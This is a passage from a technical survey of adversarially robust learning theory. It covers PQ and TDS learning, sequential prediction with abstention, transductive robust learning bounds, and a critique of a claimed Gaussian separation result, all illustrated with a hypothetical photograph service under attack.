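A parity function indicates whether an odd number of bits in some hidden set are 1. Parities are easy to PQ learn because the labels of training inputs determine the label of their bitwise sum (1100 and 0110 determine the label of 1010, for example), and the defender can abstain on any input that is not such a sum. But Rejectron's error minimizer has no known efficient implementation for parities, because nobody knows how to learn them efficiently from noisy labels. Several cryptographic systems rely on that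 problem being hard.

Conjunctions, by contrast, are very easy to learn from ordinary clean data. A conjunction is positive when every bit in a hidden set is 1. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which are positive when at least one of several conjunctions is. Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently has been an open question since 1984. In a DNF formula with s conjunctions, none of them produces false positives, and at least one covers at least 1/s of the positive examples. A reliable learner could therefore find a classifier slightly better than chance, and standard boosting methods could combine many of these into an accurate one.

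Every conjunction is also a halfspace, since it checks whether the sum of the chosen bits reaches a threshold. An efficient PQ learner for halfspaces would therefore solve the DNF problem too. Klivans and colleagues point out that the obstacle remains even if all inputs are some distance from the boundary.

### Refusing the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan tried to avoid these obstacles by giving the defender a cruder option. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), they introduced TDS learning, in which the learner either refuses the entire batch or accepts it and returns a classifier that answers on every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

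- If the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- If the training and test distributions are identical, the learner accepts.

The second condition applies only when the distributions are identical. If attackers alter a few hundred of the 10,000 pictures sent to the photograph service, a TDS learner may refuse all 10,000, while a PQ learner would still have to answer on most of the clean ones. Refusing a whole batch makes sense for a hospital that wants to know whether a model trained elsewhere works on its patients, but it would let a few hostile uploaders shut down the photograph service.

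Tolerant TDS learners must also accept when the shift is small. Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan showed in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) that a PQ learner can be turned into one. Suppose a PQ learner has error and abstention rates of at most 1%, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2%. Then the PQ learner abstains on at most 3% of the test distribution. A tolerant learner can accept if the abstention rate is at most about 3%, and answer on the inputs where the PQ learner abstained. Even if all these answers are wrong, its error rate is at most about 4%.

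Going from TDS to PQ learning is harder, because a TDS learner accepts or refuses a whole batch without identifying the suspicious inputs. Klivans and colleagues solved this in 2026. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ requirements with no abstentions. If it refuses, it has distinguished a batch of m test inputs from m training inputs. Replacing training inputs with test inputs one at a time must therefore change its decision at some point, which yields a test that can tell the source of a single input slightly better than chance, by a margin of about 1/m. The algorithm uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again in each. It stops dividing a region when the TDS learner accepts there, or when nearly all the inputs come from just one of the two distributions, test or training. The defender abstains only in regions dominated by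 test inputs. It can give any answer in regions dominated by training inputs, because test inputs almost never fall there.

Allowing an algorithm to refuse the whole batch doesn't make the computation substantially easier if the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. The DNF problem is also an obstacle to TDS learning of halfspaces.

### What makes halfspaces tractable

Most efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms* gives a theorem for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin of d-dimensional space. If the training inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution and one of these halfspaces fits all the labels, an algorithm achieves error and abstention rates of at most ε, with failure probability δ, in time

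poly(d, 1/ε) × log(1/δ).

The method was implicit in earlier work by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, who found a fully polynomial-time TDS learner for the same problem. In training, the defender estimates the direction of the boundary to within a small angle θ. The estimate can mislabel an input x only if x lies within about θ × |x| of the estimated boundary, so the defender abstains on inputs that close and answers all others. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so with θ = ε/√d the defender abstains on less than a fraction ε of the training distribution.

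This defender never uses the test batch. If its estimate is good enough, it makes no mistakes outside the doubtful region, so an attacker has no mistake to repeat. The guarantee against arbitrary inputs therefore depends only on abstention and the assumption about the training data, whereas in the interval problem it also depended on the test batch.

Halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin are harder to learn, since almost all the training inputs may lie on one side. *Tolerant Algorithms* gives the first PQ learners for them that stay efficient in theory as the dimension grows, assuming Gaussian training data. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives improved TDS algorithms for intersections of halfspaces, which answer "positive" only when several linear conditions all hold. It also proves lower bounds for statistical-query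 algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages.

A more general condition requires two low-degree polynomials, one never below the true rule and one never above it, with a small average gap between them on the training distribution. If low-degree averages on the test batch match those on the training distribution, the gap is small on the batch too, and the true rule still lies between the polynomials. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) credits earlier work with efficient TDS learning for classes that have such polynomials, even when no classifier in the class is perfect. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) achieves PQ learning and tolerant TDS learning under a version of the condition that limits only the average absolute gap. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficiently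 checkable guarantees to some neural networks, with an added assumption that ensures its tests pass when nothing has shifted.

Some of these results are possible because the usual definition requires less than ordinary learning with noisy labels does. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark* proposes a stricter error standard and shows that any efficient algorithm meeting it would also solve the noisy-label problem, so all known hardness results for that problem also apply to the stricter standard.

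Klivans and colleagues drop the assumption about the training distribution and instead let the learner request correct labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test batch. These queries make halfspaces efficiently PQ learnable for every pair of distributions. The learner uses them to locate the boundary, answers on inputs far from it, rescales the rest so that many of them also lie far from the boundary, and repeats. The learner again fixes its rule for abstaining before the attacker moves. A photograph service could pay people to label extra pictures, though an artificial picture may have no clear correct label.

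### Without a batch

Many systems have to respond to each input before the next one arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this as a stream of T inputs. In each round, the attacker either inserts an input of its choice or lets through a fresh random draw from the clean distribution. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was clean. Its score, which it wants to keep low, is

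(wrong answers on all inputs) + (abstentions on clean inputs).

Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty. A natural example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take, since each prediction is soon checked and the processor can wait instead of predicting.

If the learner cannot abstain, the attacker can keep causing mistakes even on very simple classes of rules. Suppose the true rule labels numbers above an unknown threshold positive. The attacker can keep inserting numbers between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive, where the learner can only guess. A learner that abstains in this gap makes no mistakes. It also abstains on few clean inputs, because the nth clean input can fall in the gap only if it is one of the two closest to the threshold so far, which has probability at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner abstains on fewer than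 20 clean inputs in expectation.

This strategy fails for intervals, as it did in the batch setting. The learner can no longer look at the whole batch to see which gaps are crowded, so it has to risk some wrong answers and learn from them.

### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues' learner decides when to risk a prediction by measuring how much uncertainty remains. Let V be the set of classifiers that fit what the learner has seen, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in all 2^k ways. For each new input, the learner computes how far ρ_k would fall under each possible label. If ρ_k would stay large either way, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave ρ_k larger, so a mistake removes a good part of the uncertainty. In the interval problem, a positive label would confine the interval to one gap, while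 a negative label would change little, so the learner answers "negative."

This gives on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d expected abstentions on clean inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* improves the first figure to d log T, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured. Instead of working through the values of k one at a time, its learner combines them into a single quantity,

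Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V).

Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1. The learner answers only when a mistake would cut Θ by at least a quarter, so it can make at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. It abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs in expectation. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and β = T, it makes at most 320 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs in expectation. The bounds hold even if the attacker reacts to everything the learner has done.

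### When it does not

A learner rarely knows the clean distribution, and its past inputs are a poor substitute. If those inputs were all clean, it could estimate its remaining uncertainty by removing each one in turn and checking whether the others still determine its label. But an attacker can corrupt this estimate by inserting thousands of copies of an input whose label is already known, a repetition that exposed the attacker in the batch setting. The other copies determine each copy's label, so the estimated uncertainty falls toward zero even though the learner knows no more about clean inputs than before.

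For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues avoided this problem and kept both kinds of error to about √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with errors of order T^(3/4). The guarantee assumes an oblivious attacker, which fixes its inputs and their positions in advance. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* lowers the total error to the order of √(dT). It counts the unresolved sets of past inputs instead of taking a proportion, which copies could dilute.

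No learner can improve on √(dT) by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose the attacker builds the stream from many blocks with different distributions, each containing inputs that are risky to label, and only one block, picked at random, is clean. The learner cannot tell which block is clean, so it either labels the risky inputs and makes mistakes in every block, or abstains and is penalized in the clean one. Not knowing the distribution therefore hurts more as the stream gets longer. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million raises the mistake bound for a known distribution by half, from 320 to 480, but multiplies √(dT) by ten.

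Real attackers can often watch which inputs get through and adjust. When the distribution is unknown, it remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against such attackers. Existing results require the class to have extra structure. Linear classifiers have this structure, but the bounds for p features include a factor of p^5, which is 100,000 for ten features.

The proof suggests that a trusted archive would help a great deal. It starts with a learner that has an archive of inputs known to be clean, and this learner makes only about d log T mistakes, even against an adaptive attacker. Without the archive, most of the additional mistakes come from not knowing which past inputs are clean. The photograph service has such an archive, which would help as long as tonight's honest uploads still resemble it.

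These guarantees also depend on feedback. The same paper handles the case in which the learner sees no label after abstaining, with only slightly weaker guarantees against an oblivious attacker. But a service that sends only its abstentions to human reviewers gets no feedback on its wrong answers, which the algorithms need in order to learn. Labels may also be noisy. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, gives a learner for labels flipped at random and corrects some of the proofs by Goel and colleagues.

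Computation remains the largest gap between the two settings. Calculating Θ typically takes time exponential in d. In 2023, Goel and colleagues asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm handles halfspaces in a stream, even when the clean inputs are Gaussian, and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* still lists efficient algorithms as an open problem.

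## Guarantees against small perturbations without abstaining

Rejectron's guarantee allows the photograph service to abstain on the whole batch if every uploader changes a single pixel. A service that has to file every picture needs a different guarantee. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro reintroduced the perturbation set. The attacker can change each input only within this set, and the defender has to label every input.

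### The transductive robust risk

The defender has n labeled training examples. A clean test batch contains m inputs x1, …, xm with correct labels y1, …, ym, and the attacker replaces each xi with some zi from its perturbation set. The transductive robust risk of the defender's procedure A is

E[ max over all permitted z1, …, zm of (1/m) × (number of zi to which A gives a label other than yi) ].

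The expectation E averages over random draws of the training set and the clean batch. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses the zi after seeing both draws, including the correct labels of the clean batch. It also knows the distribution the data came from, the perturbation set and every detail of A. The defender has only the training examples, the zi and the perturbation set.

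One minus this risk is the expected robust accuracy against the strongest possible attack. A theorem can give a lower bound on this accuracy, whereas experiments give only upper bounds.

### One label around each received input

Suppose the attacker may move each input by a distance of at most γ. The defender looks for a classifier h in its class that meets two conditions:

1. For every training example, h gives the correct label to all inputs within γ of it.
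2. For every received test input, h gives the same label to all inputs within γ of it.

The second condition doesn't require the label to be correct, which the defender couldn't check. The defender can label the batch with any classifier that meets both conditions.

The attacker moved each clean input by at most γ, so the clean input lies within γ of the one the defender received. Since h is constant over that neighborhood, it gives both inputs the same label. For example, if γ = 1 and the defender receives the number 0.8, the clean number was between −0.2 and 1.8. If h labels every number in that range negative, it labels the clean number negative too, even though the defender never learns that number.

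So h makes exactly as many mistakes on the attacked batch as it would on the clean one. That leaves an ordinary learning problem, in which a classifier fits the training data and has to label new inputs from the same distribution.

For perturbation sets that aren't balls, the neighborhood of a received input is the set of clean inputs that the attacker could have turned into it. For example, if the attacker can only brighten pixels, the defender has to check darker versions of each picture.

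### The error bound

The first theorem assumes a batch of m = n test inputs and two possible labels. It also assumes that some classifier in the class is correct on everything within 2γ of every clean input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the two draws,

share of the batch that h labels wrongly ≤ (d log2(2n) + log2(1/δ)) / n

for every batch the attacker could send and every h that meets the two conditions. The attacker may even decide which of the qualifying classifiers the defender uses, so the defender needs no private randomness.

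For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.33%, or at most 32 wrong labels in a batch of 10,000. For the same values, Rejectron's bound allows up to 760 wrong answers and abstentions on up to 760 clean inputs, but it holds against an attacker who can send any input.

The proof uses the same random split of 2n clean inputs as Rejectron's, which is why the logarithms are to base 2. A qualifying h is correct on the training half, so it can produce a labeling with r mistakes only if all r land in the test half. With about (2n)^d possible labelings, the chance that any with r or more mistakes gets through is at most

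(2n)^d × 2^−r.

With d = 2, n = 10,000 and r = 33, this is about 4.7%, just under the permitted 5%.

The attacker influences which classifiers qualify, but each one labels the clean inputs in one of these (2n)^d ways. Up to a logarithmic factor, the error bound therefore shrinks with d/n, while Rejectron's shrinks with the square root of d/n because its proof had to cover as many as (2n)^(2d/ε) possibilities.

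### Counting only the labelings that leave room

Many of the (2n)^d labelings can't come from a qualifying classifier, because they would require the label to change too abruptly. Montasser and colleagues therefore replace d in the theorem with a smaller number, the relaxed robust shattering dimension. This dimension is the largest k for which classifiers in the class can label some k inputs in all 2^k ways, where each classifier must give every input its label throughout some neighborhood of radius γ that contains the input.

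The relaxed dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. For example, the class of all labelings of the numbers from 0 to 1 has infinite VC dimension. With γ = 0.05, inputs with alternating labels need separate neighborhoods, each 0.1 wide except at the ends of the segment, where 0.05 is enough. Only ten fit, so the relaxed dimension is 10. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives an error bound of about 1.5%, while the VC dimension alone would give no bound.

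This doesn't help much with images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. With γ = 8/255, 16 separate neighborhoods fit along each of them, or 16^3072 altogether, so the relaxed dimension of a flexible class of image classifiers can still be far larger than any training set.

### When no classifier is perfect

Let η be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves when the attacker may move inputs by up to 2γ. If η is above zero, there may be no classifier that meets both conditions. The defender then computes two shares for each classifier: the share of training examples on which it breaks the first condition, and the share of received inputs on which it breaks the second. It picks the classifier for which the larger of the two shares is smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on the attacked batch is at most

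2η + O(sqrt((d + log(1/δ)) / n)).

The factor of 2 arises because the defender can make errors on a share η of the inputs in two ways. The chosen classifier may be wrong on a share η of the clean test inputs, as it may be on the training examples. It may also not be constant around another share η of the received inputs, so it may label those inputs differently from their clean versions. A second version of the bound uses the relaxed dimension, but has 3η in place of 2η.

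With η = 1% and unlimited data, the first version allows an error rate of about 2%. In the comparable case, Rejectron's guarantees allow an error rate of about 30% and many abstentions. Limiting how far the attacker can move an input makes imperfect classes much less of a problem, provided η is small at twice the attacker's radius.

### The price of doubling the radius

The attacker moves an input by up to γ, and the defender then checks every point within γ of the perturbed input. Some of those points can be 2γ from the clean input, so a classifier is certain to pass the check only if it is correct everywhere within 2γ of the clean input. For images with a budget of 8/255, the guarantee therefore compares the defender with the best classifier at 16/255.

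Suppose all negative inputs are at 0, all positive inputs are at 3, the two are equally common, and γ = 1. The class consists of thresholds, which label every number above some point positive. A threshold at 1.5 withstands any attack, because negatives can get no higher than 1 and positives no lower than 2. But if the attacker could move inputs by 2, negatives could reach 2 and positives could reach 1. No threshold would then withstand attacks on both negatives and positives, so η is 50% and the bound of 2η is 100%, which is trivial.

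The learner does fail in this case. Suppose the attacker moves every negative to 1 and every positive to 2. The neighborhoods the defender checks run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. The threshold at 1.5 falls inside both, so it breaks the second condition on every received input. A threshold so high that it labels everything negative looks better to the learner, because it is constant everywhere and wrong on only about half of the training examples. Every threshold the learner might choose gets about half of the batch wrong, while a service that had fixed its threshold at 1.5 would have made no mistakes.

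The learner still has a guarantee against a weaker attacker. If inputs can move by at most 0.7, the doubled radius is 1.4, the two classes stay apart, and the first theorem applies in full. In general, that theorem requires opposite classes to be more than 4γ apart, whereas a fixed threshold needs a gap of only slightly more than 2γ.

The learner also has a guarantee when few inputs are close to the other class. Suppose 49% of inputs are negatives at −10, 49% are positives at 13, 1% are negatives at 0, and 1% are positives at 3. With γ = 1, a threshold at 5 correctly classifies everything except the positives at 3, even after moves of up to 2. So η is 1%, and the guaranteed error rate on a large batch is about 2%.

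Montasser and colleagues say one can construct classes of VC dimension 1 for which the best achievable error rate is zero at the original radius and 100% at the doubled one, and that their learner fails on these classes.

### Altered training data

The theorems also hold if the attacker has perturbed the training inputs, as long as the labels are still those of the clean inputs. The reasoning is the same as for the test batch. Each clean training input lies within γ of its perturbed version, and h is correct everywhere within γ of that version, so h is also correct on the clean input. The attacker may see the training set and the test batch before choosing the changes to both together.

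For the photograph service, this would cover an archive of earlier uploads that someone had tampered with before employees labeled them correctly. Montasser and colleagues believed their guarantees were the first nontrivial ones of this kind.

### How fixed classifiers caught up

When the paper appeared, the main advantage of its method was that it needed less data. The same three researchers had shown in 2019 that a defender with enough data can learn a robust fixed classifier from any class of finite VC dimension d. But any method that must return a single member of the class can fail on a class with d = 1, however much data it has. This includes idealized adversarial training, which picks the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Their 2019 method combined many classifiers, and its error bound grew exponentially with d.

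*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the two bounds. Up to logarithms and constants, the bound for fixed classifiers is 2^d/n and the transductive bound is d/n. With d = 10, the fixed-classifier bound would require about a hundred times as much data as the transductive one, and with d = 20, about fifty thousand times as much.

When Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) published *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, the known bounds for fixed classifiers were still exponential. Their approach avoided an exponential bound by settling for a weaker guarantee, similar to the transductive learner's, which compared the defender with the best classifier at a somewhat larger radius. The resulting bound also grew with the number of input dimensions.

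Two papers closed the gap. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proves a bound linear in d for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier, and a similar bound with extra logarithmic factors for classes without one. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the first result, and proves the second without the extra factors. In both papers, the defender trains many robust classifiers on random parts of the training data and lets them vote, without having to double the radius.

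Voting helps because the attacker needs a single permitted change that fools at least half of the classifiers, not just one of them. Montasser shows that this is rare, even for classes in which each classifier on its own can be fooled on a large share of inputs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove it by a counting argument. Their defender trains one classifier on every possible subset of the training data. Suppose we leave out a training example, and the classifiers trained without it vote wrongly on some permitted version of it. Then at least half of them are wrong on that version, while every classifier trained with the example is right. So a classifier that makes r such mistakes must have been trained without r particular examples, which is true of only a 2^−r share of all subsets. But a class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different patterns of mistakes. If the vote failed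 on too many left-out examples, some pattern with many mistakes would have to occur for far more subsets than that share allows. The vote can therefore fail on at most 60d of the left-out examples, however large the training set.

For d = 2 and n = 10,000, this gives an average robust error rate of at most about 1.2%. The transductive bound is lower, at 0.33%, but the constant 60 in the new bound comes from a proof written for simplicity, and the new result only requires the classes to be separable at γ. When no classifier is perfect, the new bound approaches the best error rate at γ, while the transductive bound approaches twice the best error rate at 2γ.

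Montasser and colleagues had left open whether any transductive learner could match the best classifier at the original radius. The 2026 results also answer that question, because a transductive defender can always ignore the batch. The exponential advantage of 2021 reflected what researchers could then prove about fixed classifiers, and it no longer supports the view that a defender needs less data if it sees the batch first.

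The transductive learner is still simpler, since it needs only one classifier. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that can only request robust fits to labeled data must request at least 2^(d+1) − 1 of them, even with unlimited data. For halfspaces, a number proportional to d is enough. Comparing the number of fits isn't entirely fair, because the transductive learner must also choose labels for the unlabeled test inputs in its single fit, which may be harder to compute. The 2026 theorems also assume clean training data.

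### The suggestion for neural networks

Montasser and colleagues suggest applying their learner to deep networks by running adversarial training on the labeled training data and the unlabeled attacked batch together. The network should give the correct label to every permitted version of each training image, and it should give each image in the batch the same label as that image's neighbors. The photograph service would retrain overnight on its archive and the new uploads, penalizing the network whenever a small change to an upload changes the predicted category.

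Robustness around a known set of images may be easier to achieve than robustness everywhere. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and this method would include the new images in training.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work. A sufficiently flexible network could fit the archive perfectly and be constant around every upload, yet give every upload the wrong label. The proof rules this out only when the class can produce far fewer than 2^n labelings. The bound for imperfect classes is at least 2η, so it guarantees nothing if η is above 50%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues tested mislabeled 55.7% of images at 8/255. If the best network of that kind does no better at 16/255, then 2η is more than 100%.

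Researchers have tested related methods, but apparently not this one on its own. Palumbo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neither this theory nor Goldwasser and colleagues' had yet led to a practical defense for deep networks. They built a defense that starts from the same learner but also abstains on some inputs, so its robust accuracy depends partly on which abstentions count as correct. Chen and colleagues had already reported gains from adversarially retraining a network for each new batch, but they used fresh private randomness each time, so the gains may not come from the batch.

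## Whether choosing the model after the attack helps in theory

The 2026 bounds for fixed classifiers removed one reason to wait for the test batch before choosing a model, but a more general reason remains. The attacker has to commit to a batch first, so the defender can choose a model to suit it. Choosing last never hurts a defender who chooses well. Whether it helps depends on what the defender can learn from the batch and how much computing each side can do.

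### The argument from the order of moves

Let L(F, V′) be the share of the attacked batch V′ that the model F gets wrong. For any class of models,

max over V′ of [min over F of L(F, V′)] ≤ min over F of [max over V′ of L(F, V′)].

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker picks a batch and the defender then picks the best model for it. On the right side, the defender picks first. The inequality holds because a defender who moves second can still use the best fixed model, and may find a better one for that batch. In an appendix to their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues present this max-min inequality as a first sign that the transductive setting is easier for the defender.

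The difference between the best model fixed before the attack and the best one chosen after it can be large. Suppose a batch contains one number, which is 0 if its label is negative and 3 if positive, and the attacker can move it by up to 2. Every fixed threshold is wrong at least half the time. But after the attack, some threshold is always right, because a very high one labels the number negative and a very low one labels it positive.

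The same holds for large batches if the class is rich enough. Chen and colleagues state that with infinite VC dimension a perfect model always exists, so the left side is zero. But infinite VC dimension only guarantees that the class can label *some* batches of each size in every way, and the argument requires this for every batch the attacker might send. It also requires that the attacker be unable to turn two inputs with different labels into the same input. Both conditions plausibly hold for large neural networks when the attacker makes small changes to photographs.

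However, choosing the model that achieves the minimum on the left requires knowing the labels. In the threshold example, the defender has to know whether the number is positive before it can pick the right threshold, which makes the threshold unnecessary. If the photograph service sorts 10,000 uploads into ten categories, there are 10^10,000 ways to label the batch, and the service can't tell from the uploads alone which one the perfect model would produce.

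For a defender without labels, the error of the best updating rule is at least the left side of the inequality, where the defender has the labels, and at most the right side, which the defender can match by ignoring the batch. With a rich class, the left side is zero, so the inequality doesn't show how much the defender gains. Chen and colleagues likewise note that the value of the game doesn't show whether good algorithms exist that use only unlabeled data.

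### A batch of one

If the batch contains a single input, moving last gives a deterministic defender no advantage at all. Suppose the service receives one upload x′, retrains on it with the updating rule Γ, and classifies it with the resulting model. The whole procedure takes in a picture and gives out a label, so it is itself a classifier:

g(x′) = Γ(D, {x′})(x′).

The service could define g before the upload arrives, because g depends only on the training data D and the rule Γ. An attacker who knows D and Γ also knows g. As Montasser and colleagues point out, the transductive robust risk for a batch of one therefore equals the ordinary robust risk of g. Robust risk counts every input for which a harmful change exists, whether or not anyone can find that change. Running g may be slow, because each call involves a round of training, and an attacker may struggle to compute its gradient, but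 neither difficulty lowers the robust risk.

If Γ draws hidden random numbers, g becomes a randomized classifier. A fixed model can draw them too, so the order of moves still makes no difference. A stateful defense such as RMC, which handles one input at a time, amounts to a new g in each round.

The classifier g usually doesn't belong to the class that Γ chooses from. For example, Γ might return a straight-line boundary for every upload, but a different line each time, so the boundary of g could have any shape. This helps explain why Montasser and colleagues' transductive learner could return a single member of the class, even though for some classes no fixed member is good enough.

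A transductive defender never loses much by restricting itself to labelings that the class can produce. Suppose some procedure labels a share ε of the batch wrongly, and the class can produce the true labeling. The defender can replace the procedure's labeling with the closest one that the class can produce. The true labeling differs from the procedure's on a share ε of the batch, so the closest one differs on at most ε, and its error is at most 2ε. If the best classifier in the class has a robust error of η and the procedure achieves η + ε, the same reasoning shows that the defender's error is at most 3η + 2ε.

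### Why the conversion fails for batches

Without an attacker, the defender can also turn a transductive learner that needs a large batch into a fixed classifier. Suppose the defender has 10,000 labeled examples and wants to classify a new input x. The defender keeps the labels of 5,000 examples, removes the labels of 4,999 others, shuffles x in among those, and runs the transductive learner on the resulting batch of 5,000 inputs. Since x comes from the same distribution as the rest, it is as likely to be misclassified as any other input in the batch. The fixed classifier therefore has the same expected error as the transductive learner with 5,000 training examples and 5,000 test inputs.

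The transductive learner is designed for a batch whose inputs the attacker has altered jointly, but the defender has only clean examples to use as stand-ins and can't reproduce those alterations. If the defender uses the clean examples as they are, the attacker's task is easier because it knows which input counts and can put all its effort into that one.

An artificial updating rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose the rule labels every picture correctly except the one that differs most from the rest of the batch. In a batch of 5,000, it makes one mistake however the attacker alters the pictures, an error rate of 0.02%. The converted classifier instead applies the rule to one attacked picture and 4,999 clean stand-ins. If the attacker can always make its picture differ most from the rest, the converted classifier is wrong every time.

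The transductive risk can exceed the risk of the converted classifier, because altering the other pictures can also cause errors. The converted classifier's risk is therefore not always the loose upper bound that Montasser and colleagues describe. A rule that labels every picture correctly when one is altered, but mislabels the whole batch when two are, would have no errors after conversion and an error rate of 100% in the transductive game. Neither risk bounds the other, so the equivalence for a batch of one does not show whether a defender can gain from a large batch.

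### A defender who knows the distribution

In one case the answer is clear even for large batches. Suppose three kinds of picture are equally common, and there are three altered images, a, b and c. The attacker can turn the first kind into a or b, the second into b or c, and the third into c or a. A fixed, deterministic classifier has to assign one kind to each altered image. At best it protects one kind completely and fails on the other two, for an error rate of 67%. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible kinds is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does.

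A defender who sees the whole batch can't do better than 50% if the attacker also tosses a coin for each image. An image a is then equally likely to have come from the first kind or the third, and the other images in the batch don't help the defender tell which.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem extends this to every finite problem in which the defender knows the distribution of clean inputs and labels. The attacker can always randomize each input separately so that no defender, with or without the batch, achieves a lower error rate than the best randomized fixed classifier. For a defender with full knowledge and unlimited computing power, the batch therefore helps no more than random numbers hidden from the attacker. Any further gain from moving last must come from gaps in the defender's knowledge of the distribution or from limits on computing.

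### A claimed separation with Gaussian data

Chen and colleagues looked for a gain of the first kind. They state a theorem about a problem on which a transductive defender makes far fewer errors than any inductive learner. For example, with suitable numbers of features and training examples, every inductive learner has an error of at least 49.5%, while the transductive defender's error is at most 1%.

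Each input is a list of p numbers, called features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y × μ plus Gaussian noise, where μ is an unknown list of p numbers whose average square is 1. The noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, far larger than 1. A learner can infer little about the label from any single feature, but it can combine a very large number of them. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, and these small changes can also add up. The test batch contains one input.

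The defender's algorithm works as follows.

1. Before the attack, divide the training examples into two groups. Multiply each input in the first group by its label, take the average, and rescale it to length 1. The result is a direction θ, a rough estimate of the direction of μ.
2. After receiving x′, tilt θ toward x′ until the resulting linear classifier labels x′ positive by a set margin. Separately, tilt θ away from x′ until the classifier labels x′ negative by the same margin.
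3. Try both classifiers on the second group of training examples, which the defender has held in reserve. Count how often each one fails to give the correct label by a margin t.
4. Give x′ the label that comes from the classifier with fewer failures.

If x′ is positive, it points slightly in the direction of μ, so tilting the classifier toward x′ improves it a little and tilting it away makes it a little worse. The defender only has to choose between two classifiers, which takes fewer examples than estimating μ well enough to be robust everywhere.

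The proof shows that the classifier with the correct label has a lower failure rate on the whole distribution, whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent examples is likely to stray from its expected value, so this classifier will probably also have fewer failures on the reserved examples. The inequality applies only if the two classifiers were chosen without regard to the reserved examples.

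That condition does not hold in Chen and colleagues' game, because the attacker receives the whole training set D, including the reserved examples, before it chooses x′. The proof nevertheless treats x′ as independent of this data. Both classifiers depend on x′, so the attacker can pick an x′ for which the reserved examples give a misleading result.

A better proof can't close this gap, because of the equivalence for a batch of one. The algorithm is deterministic once D is given, so it amounts to a fixed classifier g. By the first half of the theorem, every learner in the inductive setting, including the one that outputs g, has an error rate of nearly 50% or more when the attacker also sees D. By the second half, the same procedure is almost always right. Chen and colleagues take the first half from earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues and state it for every learner. If it does hold for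 every learner, the second half must be false for an attacker who sees D.

The attacker multiplies each reserved input by its label and averages the results. This average is mostly noise, but it is the same noise that the defender will use to compare its two classifiers. The attacker then shifts each feature of x by ε, against the sign of the average if x is positive and with it if x is negative.

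For a numerical example, let there be a trillion features, with every entry of μ equal to 1 or −1, σ about 2,236 and ε = 0.5. The defender has 1,250 training examples. It estimates θ from 250 of them, reserves 625 and leaves the rest unused. These numbers satisfy the explicit limits that the proof places on the size of the training set. The following approximate failure rates, calculated from the algorithm, are for the two classifiers on the reserved examples:

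| | Classifier giving the correct label | Classifier giving the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60% | 66% |
| Best attack without seeing the reserved examples | 61% | 65% |
| Attack using the reserved examples | nearly 100% | under 1% |

If the attacker can't see the reserved examples, it can only halve the difference between the classifiers, and the defender still chooses correctly about 94% of the time. When the attacker can see them, the defender chooses the wrong label almost every time.

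The algorithm does work if the defender keeps the reserved examples secret, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies. But the protection would come from the secrecy of the data, not from choosing the model after the attack. A defender with secret training data could do equally well by deploying g as a fixed classifier, since the attacker wouldn't know g.

The main text of Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, does not include the theorem. Its evidence that retraining can help is experimental.

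### Attacks that defeat every efficient defender

The other possible source of a gain is limited computing power. Here, too, choosing the model after the attack can fail to help, because some inputs defeat every defender with a given amount of computing power, even those who study the inputs first.

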